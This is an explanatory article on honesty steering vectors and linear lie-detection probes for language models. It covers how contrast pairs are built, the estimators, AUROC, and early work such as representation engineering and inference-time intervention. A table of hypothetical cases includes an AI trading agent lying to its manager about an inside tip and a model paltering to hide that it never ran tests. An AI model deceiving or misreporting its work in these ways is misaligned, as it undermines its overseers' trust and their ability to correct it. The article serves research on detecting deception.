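# Steering vectors for honesty in language models, and whether they transfer across tasks

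## Background: activations, directions, and the difference between honesty and truthfulness

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it produces text, to change its behaviour. An honesty steering vector is meant to make the model say what it takes to be true. Researchers can also use the same vector to detect lies, by measuring how far the model's activity already points in the vector's direction. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) present both uses as one method in *Representation Engineering*, with honesty as their first detailed example. They obtain the vector by comparing a model's activity when it is instructed to be honest with its activity when it is instructed to be dishonest.

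Such a method is of interest because a false answer looks much the same whatever produced it. The model may lack the right information, be playing a character, or have the right answer available and give another. Developers worry most about strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The usual argument for examining a model's internals is that a sufficiently capable deceiver would be very hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour alone.

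### How a transformer turns text into vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, and most work on honesty directions takes its activations from the residual stream.

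Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's stream into another's, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a text-generating model, attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole input. The model predicts the next token from that vector. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers, and anyone looking for honesty in them has to choose which tokens and layers to examine.

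Two of the properties that Elhage and colleagues describe explain why researchers look for directions. First, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is no reason to expect a single position in the vector, such as the 17th number, to mean anything by itself, and a weighted combination of many numbers is a more natural way to represent a concept. Second, each layer changes the stream by adding a vector to it, and a researcher can do the same from outside. Whatever is added stays there for later layers to use unless one of them removes it.

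### Directions, reading and steering

A concept lies along a direction if activations shift consistently one way when the concept is present and the other way when it is absent. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that language models encode many concepts this way, but this doesn't establish that honesty is one of them.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose an activation is h = (3, 1) and the honesty direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of h on v is their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and sums them: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A second activation, (−1, 2), scores −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0, so it counts as less honest. Scoring activations this way is called reading. The score depends only on position along v, so the activation (1, 2.5) also scores 2.6, even though it differs from (3, 1) and might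 come from a quite different text.

To steer a model, the researcher picks a strength α and replaces the activation h with h + αv at the chosen layers and tokens. With α = 2, the example becomes (4.2, 2.6), and its projection on v rises by exactly α, from 2.6 to 4.6. Subtracting the vector lowers the projection instead.

The example also shows the main difficulty in steering for honesty. Suppose the first of the two numbers encodes how obedient the model is, so that obedience has the direction (1, 0). This direction is not at right angles to v, so steering towards honesty also raises obedience, from 3 to 4.2. A model that becomes more obedient will get a higher honesty score even if its honesty has not changed. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, far more directions can be at right angles to each other, but that does not guarantee that honesty and obedience are.

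A linear probe is a classifier built on the same dot product. It computes w · h + b, where w is a weight vector and b a constant, and classifies the activation as a lie if the result exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit w and b to activations they have already labelled. They prefer a linear classifier because a more powerful one might work out the answer for itself, whereas a linear probe can do little more than detect what the model already represents. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* acknowledges that this makes misreading a probe's result less likely but still possible. Probing is also correlational. The glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a probe can succeed on information the model never uses. Steering is a stronger test because it changes the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Zou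 and colleagues therefore treat reading accuracy as evidence of correlation only, and call for manipulation experiments before making causal claims.

### Scoring a detector, and testing it away from home

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that separates the groups completely gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5.

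AUROC values below 0.5 are easy to misread. An AUROC of 0 means that every honest answer scored above every lie. The detector separates the two groups perfectly but has the labels reversed, so multiplying its scores by −1 changes the AUROC to 1. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores provide no usable ranking. For clinical diagnostic tests, *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces values below 0.5 to a wrongly set test direction and recommends reversing it.

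Reversing a lie detector's sign is harmless if the same reversal works on every dataset. But if a direction ranks lies above honest answers on one dataset and below them on another, a user with a new dataset and no labels cannot tell which way to read it. AUROC also does not use a threshold, so a detector may rank examples well in a new setting while the threshold from the old one flags everything or nothing.

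A test setting can be more or less new. An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same kind as those used to find the direction. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ in topic, format, or the model's reason for lying. Zou and colleagues use both. In their in-distribution test, they again instruct the model to be honest or dishonest, but on held-out examples. In their out-of-distribution test, they give no such instruction, but the scenario gives the model an incentive to lie.

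An in-distribution test cannot distinguish honesty from anything that always accompanies it in the data. If the word "untruthful" appears in the prompt of every dishonest example and no honest one, a probe that detects only that word will get a perfect score on held-out examples with the same pattern. Only examples without this pattern, such as honest answers to prompts containing "untruthful", can show that the probe is detecting the word rather than dishonesty.

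### Truthfulness, honesty and lying

In everyday speech "honest" and "truthful" are near synonyms. Research on AI needs them apart, and the standard definitions come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They define three properties of a system, each of which holds for every statement S:

- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.
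- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system says only what it believes, so it is truthful if all its beliefs are true. If it is poorly informed, it may still say false things. A system that never says anything is trivially truthful and honest, so Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for informativeness too.

A model can be honest and still be wrong. Suppose its training text ends just before an election, and a user later asks who the prime minister is. The model names the person who has since lost office, which is false but consistent with everything else it says on the subject. A model can also be dishonest while saying something true. Suppose it has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and its user tells it to mislead an opponent in a quiz, so it answers "Canberra". *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia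 of Philosophy, gives a human example from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery.

On the traditional definition in that entry, the prisoner lied. A lie is a statement made to another person that the speaker believes to be false and intends that person to believe, whether or not it is actually false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models. A model lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement. Other authors drop the intention and ask only whether the model states something it believes to be false. Evans and colleagues instead drop belief, because it is unclear how to ascribe beliefs to many AI systems. They define an AI "lie"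 as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. The prisoner's remark would not be a lie under their definition, because it was true. Research on lie detection mostly uses definitions based on belief.

Because the definition of lying depends on what the model believes, an answer alone can't show whether the model is lying. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may be lying or mistaken, and even the correct answer, Canberra, may be a lie if the model believes it is false. To label an example as dishonest, a researcher therefore needs separate evidence of what the model believes. Ren and colleagues ask about the same fact three times with no pressure to lie, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the replies disagree, they record no belief and so don't count the answer as a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie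 Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) draw five answers from the model in its ordinary role of helpful assistant and call a consistent stance its default belief. They count any contradiction of that stance as a lie, even when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist who would believe what it says.

This choice is debatable. Smith and colleagues object that what a model believes in one context may not be what it believes in another. If a prompt tells Google's model Gemini that it is Qwen, a different company's model, and Gemini then introduces itself as Qwen, the prompt may have changed what Gemini believes about itself, which would make the introduction honest. The better a model lies, the harder it is to tell a lie from a sincere false belief. Follow-up questions can reveal that a model is confused, but a model that is keeping up a deception will answer them deceptively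 too.

The distinction also matters for interpreting claims that steering "improved honesty". If the test only checks answers against the facts, a higher score may mean that the model has stopped misreporting its beliefs, or that it has become better at finding the right answer. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present gains in capability as gains in honesty.

### Three things an honesty vector might capture

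A vector labeled "honesty" may respond to the truth of the statement, an intent to deceive, or compliance with an instruction to lie. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

| Situation | Is the statement true? | Does the model intend to deceive? | Is it following an instruction to say something false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with outdated training text names a former prime minister | No | No | No |
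| A user who knows better tells the model to say that the Earth is flat, and it does | No | No | Yes |
| A model acting as a trading agent denies to its manager that it used an inside tip | No | Yes, unless it is only playing a part | No |
| A manager asks whether the tests passed; the model, to hide that it never ran them, replies that the test suite is very thorough, which is so | Yes | Yes | No |

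The last row is what philosophers call a palter, a true statement meant to mislead. A detector of false statements would miss it. Further questions might help, because the answer to a direct "did you run them?" would have to be either an admission or a false statement.

Researchers disagree about what the usual method, contrasting honest with dishonest instructions, isolates. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) holds that it isolates the intent to deceive, whatever the subject, so a probe for outright lies should respond similarly to a lie about the size of whales and a lie about a historical date. Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt this: a model instructed to lie may be like an actor, who says false things without trying to fool anybody. In that case, there would be no deceptive intent for a vector to capture.

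Obedience complicates things further because its relation to lying depends on the setting. Developers train models to be honest, so a lie in an ordinary conversation goes against the model's training, and von Klinski and colleagues suspect that models may therefore represent dishonesty and non-compliance together. But when a model is instructed to lie, lying is compliant. A direction that actually tracked obedience could therefore rank lies correctly in one of these settings and in reverse in the other.

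Researchers tell a model to answer simple factual questions both honestly and dishonestly, and compute a direction from the difference in its activations. The question of transfer is whether this direction also detects lies that the same model tells about something else, in a longer exchange, for a reason that nobody gave it. A further question is whether adding the direction to the model's activations makes it tell the truth in those cases.

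## How an honesty direction is computed from contrasting prompts

To compute an honesty direction, a researcher writes pairs of prompts, records the model's activations on them, and reduces those activations to one vector. At each step, the researcher makes a choice that can cause the vector to capture something besides honesty.

### Writing the contrast pairs

The usual design is the instructed pair. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a version from the safety organisation Apollo Research. They turn each of 306 true statements into two short conversations, one opening with an instruction that the assistant is honest and the other with an instruction that it is deceptive. In both, the user then asks for a fact. The researchers also write the start of the model's reply, which is the true statement without its last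 five words. For a fact about Pluto, both replies start with "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".

At this stage, the model processes the text without generating any, and the researchers record its activations. Both replies are the same fragment of a true sentence, so neither conversation contains a lie. At most, the activations differ in what the model is preparing to generate next.

The researchers cut the statement short so that either an honest or a deceptive speaker could continue it. After "The blue whale is the", an honest speaker can continue with "largest" and a deceptive one with "smallest". If the reply included "largest", the deceptive assistant would have told the truth, and the activations might reflect this mismatch as well as the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* makes the related point that a probe trained without the end of the statement cannot learn from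 whether the statement is true.

Researchers compare only the reply tokens, because a probe also fitted to the instructions could just detect the word "honest" or "deceptive". The reply is the same text under both instructions, so any difference in its activations must come from attention to the instruction. In the Pluto example, the comparison uses 7 of the conversation's 56 tokens.

Subtracting one activation from the other removes what the two conversations share, such as the subject of Pluto and the grammar of the sentence, but not the other effects of the instruction. Zou and colleagues instruct the model to pretend to be "an honest" or "a dishonest" person making statements about the world. A chat model already behaves much like an honest person, so the dishonest instruction requires more acting. The difference may therefore include a contrast between ordinary behaviour and acting.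 Averaging over more statements would not remove this contrast, because it is present in every pair.

One statement can supply many pairs. The vgel.me programming tutorial *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* computes an honesty vector from about 300 facts. It cuts each fact off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, always leaving out at least the last five tokens. A fact of 20 tokens gives 14 pairs this way. These pairs overlap heavily, so they add less information than 14 separate facts would.

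Other designs let the replies differ. Von Klinski and colleagues ask for a fact, such as which country the city of Krasnodar is in, and label a true completion ("Russia") honest and a false one ("South Africa") deceptive. They add negated versions, in which "is not in Russia" is the deceptive completion, so that the association of Krasnodar with Russia does not by itself reveal the label. In another set, they instruct the model to answer every question with "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The honest answer, "Yes", disobeys the instruction, whereas in the first set an honest answer does what the user asked. Unlike instructed pairs alone, the two sets combined make obedience a poor guide to the label.

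### Recording the activations

Each token has one activation per layer, and the researcher must decide which to keep. Zou and colleagues distinguish concepts, such as the happiness of a scenario, from functions, things the model does, such as being honest. For a concept, they usually ask the model about it and record the activations at the last token before its answer. For a function, they record the activations at every token of the reply, because the model has to be honest or dishonest each time it predicts a token.

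Choosing which token's activations to record can go wrong in simple ways. Marks and Tegmark (2023), who study truth directions in *The Geometry of Truth*, record activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, with statements ending in "China" close together whether true or false. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which extracts a vector for whether a model is under evaluation, reports that fixed token positions often landed on padding, the filler that makes inputs equally long, or on the marker that ends a text. The fix was to locate the closing parenthesis of the multiple-choice answer separately for each model.

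If the researcher keeps several tokens, they have to combine them, which is called pooling. Bajwa and Poesio compare three methods:

- Last-token pooling keeps only the final activation.
- Mean pooling gives every token equal weight. Because the score is a dot product, averaging the activations and then scoring gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores.
- Attention pooling learns a second vector that gives each token a weight, and then scores the weighted average.

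The best pooling method depends on where the two texts differ. Bajwa and Poesio also study sycophancy, using replies that share an opening and differ mostly in their final content word. Last-token pooling detected sycophancy best in these replies, because averaging diluted the one informative word with many uninformative ones.

The last step is to choose a layer. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio tested all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by cross-validation. They repeatedly fitted a direction on four fifths of the training data and scored it on the rest, keeping the two members of each pair together. They chose layer 12, which had an AUROC of 1.000, but every layer from 11 to 20 reached at least 0.996. Such similar scores on the training task provide little basis for predicting which of these ten layers will work on another task.

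### Three ways to compute the direction

Suppose that a model's activations have only three numbers and that the researcher has recorded two pairs:

| Pair | Honest | Deceptive | Honest minus deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 5) | (2, 1, 5) | (2, 0, 0) |

The third number might encode the topic. It differs between the pairs but not within them, so it cancels in the last column.

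**Difference of means.** Write μ⁺ for the average honest activation, μ⁻ for the average deceptive one, and dᵢ for the difference within pair i. With N pairs, the direction is

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

In the example, v = (3.5, 1.5, 2.5) − (1.5, 0.5, 2.5) = (2, 1, 0). *DISCO* (2025) calls this the most common kind of steering vector.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the mean of the honest-minus-deceptive differences to every deceptive activation minimizes the average squared distance to the honest partners, compared with adding any other single vector. In the example, that minimum is 1, because adding v leaves each deceptive activation a distance of 1 from its partner. The theorem concerns only distances between activations in the training pairs. It does not show that the model's answers will become honest,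 or that the same vector is best for other prompts.

**Principal component of the differences.** Zou and colleagues call their procedure linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of the vectors, but here that removes the average difference, which is what the researcher wants. In the example, subtracting (2, 1, 0) from the two differences leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The first principal component is then (0, 1, 0), which describes how the pairs differ from each other but misses the first number, where honest and deceptive activations differ most consistently.

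LAT avoids this by reversing every second difference:

v = first principal component of { (−1)ⁱ dᵢ }

The differences become (2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), up to an overall sign. Subtracting their average, (0, 1, 0), leaves (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). These vary only along (2, 1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means.

With more pairs, the two methods can give different directions. Suppose each difference consists of a shift m, common to all pairs, plus variation specific to the pair. The alternating signs turn the common shift into variation along m. If m is large compared with the pair-specific variation, PCA returns a direction close to m. If the differences vary more along another direction, PCA may return that one instead, whereas the difference of means averages this variation out.

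In full, the procedure for honesty is:

1. Put each statement into the honest and the dishonest template.
2. Record the activations at the chosen tokens and layer.
3. Subtract within each pair, normalise the differences, and reverse the sign of every second one.
4. Take the first principal component.
5. Choose its sign.

The last step is necessary because PCA finds a line but not which way the vector should point along it, so (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0) are equally good answers. Zou and colleagues choose the sign using labelled examples. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, checks whether the positive examples score higher on average and reverses the vector if they do not. It also offers another way to avoid the subtraction problem, by measuring each activation from the midpoint of its pair. In the example, this gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.62, 0), which is close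 to (2, 1, 0) but puts slightly more weight on the second number.

Im and Li criticise PCA because it cannot find a direction when all the differences are identical and nothing varies. But the formula they attribute to Zou and colleagues omits the alternating signs. With the signs, identical differences become a vector and its opposite, and PCA recovers the direction exactly. Im and Li also report that PCA steers much worse than the difference of means. For example, on questions about accepting correction, PCA reaches 68% accuracy and the difference of means reaches 90%. If their code follows their formula, these experiments test a weaker method than LAT.

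**Logistic regression.** This is a standard way to fit a linear probe. It estimates the probability that an activation is honest as

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and adjusts w and b to give the correct labels high probability. A penalty on the size of w keeps it from growing without limit. The weight vector w is then the direction. In the example, with a very small penalty, the fitted boundary is the one with the widest gap between the two classes, and its weights are in the ratio 26 : 1 : −5.

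This is far from (2, 1, 0). The second number gets almost no weight because it does not differ in pair 2. The third gets a negative weight, although its average is the same in both classes. Logistic regression uses it to offset differences between topics, which makes the boundary safer but w a worse description of how honest and deceptive activations differ. Marks and Tegmark describe the general problem. If another feature's direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature.

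The same tilt can help with classification. Marks and Tegmark produce it by replacing the difference of means, v, with Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers in an activation vary together within each class. They apply this correction only to new examples of the same kind as the training data. On other datasets, they use plain v because the interfering features may vary differently. Bajwa and Poesio find that, for deception, logistic regression is the best detector outside the training distribution, while the difference of means has the larger steering effect.

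### Scoring a new reply

With v = (2, 1, 0), the score v · h is 8 and 9 for the two honest activations and 2 and 5 for the two deceptive ones. To classify activations, *DISCO* uses the score of the midpoint between the class averages as a cut-off. Here the midpoint is (2.5, 1, 2.5), which scores 6, so this cut-off classifies all four examples correctly.

Now suppose that the second number encodes the length of the reply. The honest reply in pair 1 is longer than the deceptive one, so length has entered v. A short honest reply with activation (3, −3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 and counts as deceptive. Its first number is the same as in the first honest example, and only its length has pulled it below the cut-off. The estimators treat it differently:

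| Method | Direction | Cut-off | Score of the short honest reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, or LAT before scaling to length 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | Deceptive |
| PCA without alternating signs | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −3 | Deceptive |
| Logistic regression | (26, 1, −5) | 54 | 70 | Honest |

Logistic regression classifies the short reply correctly only because the two replies in pair 2 have the same length. If the honest reply had been two units longer in that pair as well, logistic regression would have given length as much weight as the first number and also misclassified the short reply as deceptive. No estimator can separate two properties that always change together in the training pairs.

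Instructed pairs keep the recorded text the same length, but the instruction may still change the length or tone of the reply the model would write next. Researchers cannot fully control for these differences by matching the text.

### Steering, calibration and removal

Steering turns h into h′ = h + αv. With α = 1, the deceptive activation (2, 1, 5) becomes (4, 2, 5), and its score rises from 5 to 10. The steered activation now matches its honest partner, (4, 1, 5), in the first number, but its second number is higher, which encodes a longer reply. Its score is also higher than that of either real honest example, because steering adds v · v = 5 to every score.

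A strength of 1 has a clear meaning in this case: it moves the average deceptive activation exactly onto the average honest one. Other estimators produce vectors of arbitrary length, so Marks and Tegmark rescale each direction until adding it once gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. For a weight vector w, this means multiplying by

(w · μ⁺ − w · μ⁻) / (w · w)

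Bajwa and Poesio use the same rule so they can compare directions at equal strength, and they test values of α from −2 to 2. Their vectors point towards deception, so a positive α is meant to make the model more deceptive.

For any direction other than the difference of means, however, this calibration matches only the score. The logistic regression vector in the example becomes about (1.96, 0.08, −0.38) after rescaling. Adding it moves the average deceptive activation to (3.46, 0.58, 2.12), which has the same score along w as the honest average, (3.5, 1.5, 2.5), but is a different point. Adding the difference of means makes the two averages match along every direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows that, for 36 behaviours, adding the difference of means to the negative activations made them overlap with the positive ones even along the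 direction that logistic regression had found.

Without calibration, strengths from different studies aren't comparable. If a researcher scales v to length 1, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does, α must be √5, or about 2.24, to produce a shift as large as the one in the example. A small change in strength can also change the model's answer. The vgel.me tutorial adds a vector at each of 13 layers of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B and asks the model what to tell a boss after a late party. The model's excuse is that the party was a work event at a strength of −1.5, and that the sky was green at −2. Steering several layers also compounds the effect.

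The researcher must also choose which tokens to steer. *DISCO* adds the vector at every token, while *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses each token's score to decide whether to steer it. Steering every token applies the vector to text unlike the text used to compute it. Bajwa and Poesio therefore do not steer with directions computed from the last token alone.

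Zou and colleagues describe two other operations. One removes the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

The deceptive activation (2, 1, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5), and the honest activation (4, 1, 5) becomes (0.4, −0.8, 5). Both now score 0, so v can no longer be used to tell them apart. Removing the direction can test whether the model needs it for a task, but it isn't a way to make the model honest. Here, it also puts every activation's score below the cut-off of 6.

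The other operation, h′ = h + sign(h · v) v, adds v when the score is positive and subtracts it when the score is negative. If researchers measure scores from the midpoint, this makes honest activations more honest and deceptive ones more deceptive, so it is not suited to correcting lies.

### Variants: one pair, a new vector for each input, and trained rotations

The variant that needs the least compute uses a single pair of prompts. Zou and colleagues test a version of activation addition, an earlier steering method, that works this way. It subtracts the last-token activation of a prompt asking for an untruthful answer from that of a prompt asking for a truthful one. This takes only two runs of the model, but the pair's peculiarities stay in the direction because there are no other pairs to average with. In the worked example, pair 1 alone gives (2, 2, 0), which weights length as heavily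 as the first number, and pair 2 alone gives (2, 0, 0), which gives length no weight.

Zou and colleagues also propose a contrast vector, which they recompute for every input. They run the user's question through the model twice, once asking it to be truthful and once asking it to be untruthful, and add a multiple of the difference between the two sets of activations to those of the ordinary run. When they steer several layers, they start with the earliest and recompute the difference at each later one, because changing one layer alters the activations in the layers after it. The method needs more than three times the usual computation.

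A contrast vector is computed from the new question itself, so no fixed direction has to transfer from, say, statements about planets to a question about a missed deadline. The pair of instructions must still have the intended effect on the new question. To avoid the extra computation each time the model runs, Zou and colleagues also train small additions to the model's weights, called low-rank adapters, that move its ordinary activations toward those the contrast vector would have produced.

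In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) objects to averaging for a different reason. Even if a direction separates honest from dishonest activations, steering along it may not control the model. Clark therefore uses contrasting prompts only as a starting point and finds the intervention by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce an error measure.

Clark uses 800 incomplete contrast pairs. In each pair, one prompt describes the model as honest and the other as dishonest. Both ask a question, such as what the capital of France is, and stop before the reply. If the model continued, it might answer "Paris" to one prompt and "Berlin" to the other. Something in its state must already favour one answer over the other, so Clark takes the difference between the two activations at the final token as a reference direction d. Clark estimates that about 95% of the two activations is the same.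 Some of the relevant information may also lie in earlier tokens, which this difference would miss.

Training then changes the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. Clark splits each matrix W by singular value decomposition, which expresses it as a set of input directions V, a set of output directions U, and a strength S for each matching pair. The method learns a rotation R of the input directions and a change ΔS in the strengths:

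W′(α) = U(S + αΔS) R(α) Vᵀ + W_rest

W_rest is the part of the matrix that stays fixed. Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and R(−1) undoes R(1). Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes that α = 1 and α = −1 make to the difference between honest and dishonest activations. The core of the error measure is

cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The product reaches its minimum of −1 when the two settings move the activations in exactly opposite directions along d. A further factor favours changes within a chosen set of relevant directions.

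Two constraints rule out useless solutions during training. The first limits how far steering may shift the probabilities of the next token, with a wider limit where the model was already uncertain. The second requires α = 1 and α = −1 to move the model's preference between two answers in opposite directions. Training doesn't determine which of the two settings is the honest one, because swapping them leaves the product unchanged, so Clark decides afterwards using a small validation set.

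Because the weights change, the shift depends on the input, and there is no single v for scoring a new reply. The result is therefore no longer a steering vector in the usual sense. Training a 4-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one high-end graphics processor, whereas computing an average takes seconds. The outcome also varies with the random starting point. The rotation seems essential. Removing it cut the result from 21.4 to 0.2 on a score that rises with changed answers to honesty questions and falls with changed answers to unrelated ones, though Clark ran that comparison only twice.

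### The choices a user has to make

| Choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Wording of the two instructions | The direction captures acting, tone or obedience that the wording brings with it |
| Same or different replies within a pair | Identical replies contain no lies; different ones let a probe learn particular words, or truth instead of honesty |
| Number of pairs | With few pairs, a fresh sample gives a noticeably different direction |
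| Tokens and pooling | The activations describe a word or filler, or averaging dilutes the difference |
| Layer | Many layers tie on the training task, and the best one for detection may be a poor place to steer |
| Estimator | PCA may follow unrelated variation; logistic regression may tilt away from the feature |
| Sign and cut-off | A reversed sign swaps the verdicts; a cut-off from one dataset may flag everything in another |
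| Strength | Too little has no effect, and too much produces nonsense |

The wording of the instructions seems to matter most for detection. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC on deception datasets. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. The Gemma comparison covered only three layers, so it doesn't show that a user can pick any layer. But trying different instructions is probably more useful than tuning the layer.

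*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) computed difference-of-means steering vectors for 36 behaviours, using seven prompt formats that varied in whether the prompt included an instruction, worked examples, or the answer itself. Vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost at right angles. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others on average. Several quite different vectors can apparently push a model towards the same answers, which makes it risky to treat any one of them as the model's representation of honesty. This doesn't conflict with the result in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which changed what the instructions said rather than the prompt format.

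Zou and colleagues consider 5 to 128 examples enough for LAT. Braun and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between samples, while those computed from 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. Using more examples makes the vector more consistent between samples but doesn't remove a bias that the prompts share.

Users can also check how well the pairs agree before steering. In the worked example, the two differences have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 with their average, so they point in roughly the same direction. Across the 36 behaviours, Braun and colleagues found that higher agreement predicted a larger steering effect and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Low agreement is a sign that the prompts may not isolate one direction, but high agreement is weaker evidence that they isolate honesty,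 because pairs that all differ in length would agree too.

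## The 2023 experiments that introduced honesty vectors

Four groups published closely related steering methods in 2023. Only Zou and colleagues looked for a direction specifically for honesty. The other three steered topic and sentiment, the truthfulness of answers, and behaviours such as sycophancy. But they developed much of the method, and two of them tested it on the same benchmark as Zou and colleagues.

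### Activation addition

Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by gradient descent, running a new optimisation for each vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead subtracted a model's activations on one short prompt, such as "Hate", from its activations on another, such as "Love". They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processed a new prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

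Using activation addition, Turner and colleagues showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough to create a steering vector. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL use wedding-related words in more than 90% of its continuations, up from about 2%. They did not test honesty, which is much harder to check than word use because it depends on whether the model believes what it writes.

### TruthfulQA and inference-time intervention

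Most of the early numbers on honesty and truthfulness vectors come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues chose questions that were hard for that model. They discarded those it consistently got right and used what they learned to write more. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse, possibly because they are better at learning the misconceptions in their training text.

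TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, not honesty. A model that sincerely repeats the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck gets the question wrong, and one that answers "No comment" counts as truthful even if it knows the answer. Lin and colleagues don't try to determine whether a model knows an answer, which they note would be hard to do systematically.

The benchmark also has a multiple-choice form. In the version known as MC1, the researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, rather than asking the model to pick one. The model gets the question right if the true answer has the highest probability.

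Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) were the first of the four groups to steer for truth, in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They cite an online post in which Turner's team steered GPT-2-XL, though Turner and colleagues describe the two methods as independent. Li and colleagues found that probes on LLaMA-7B's activations separated true from false answers with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. Their method tries to close this gap by moving the activations towards those of true answers.

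Li and colleagues steered individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention, rather than the whole residual stream. They fit a separate linear probe to each head, using answers labelled true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out answers. Li and colleagues then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main setting, by adding the difference between each head's mean activations on true and false answers. They scaled each shift by how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction.

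Steering improved written answers much more than multiple-choice answers. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score for written answers that are both truthful and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, while multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. In one comparison, where each method could use 5% of the questions, the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering. It raised LLaMA-7B's score on written answers from 30.5% to 49.5%, while steering raised it to 43.5%.

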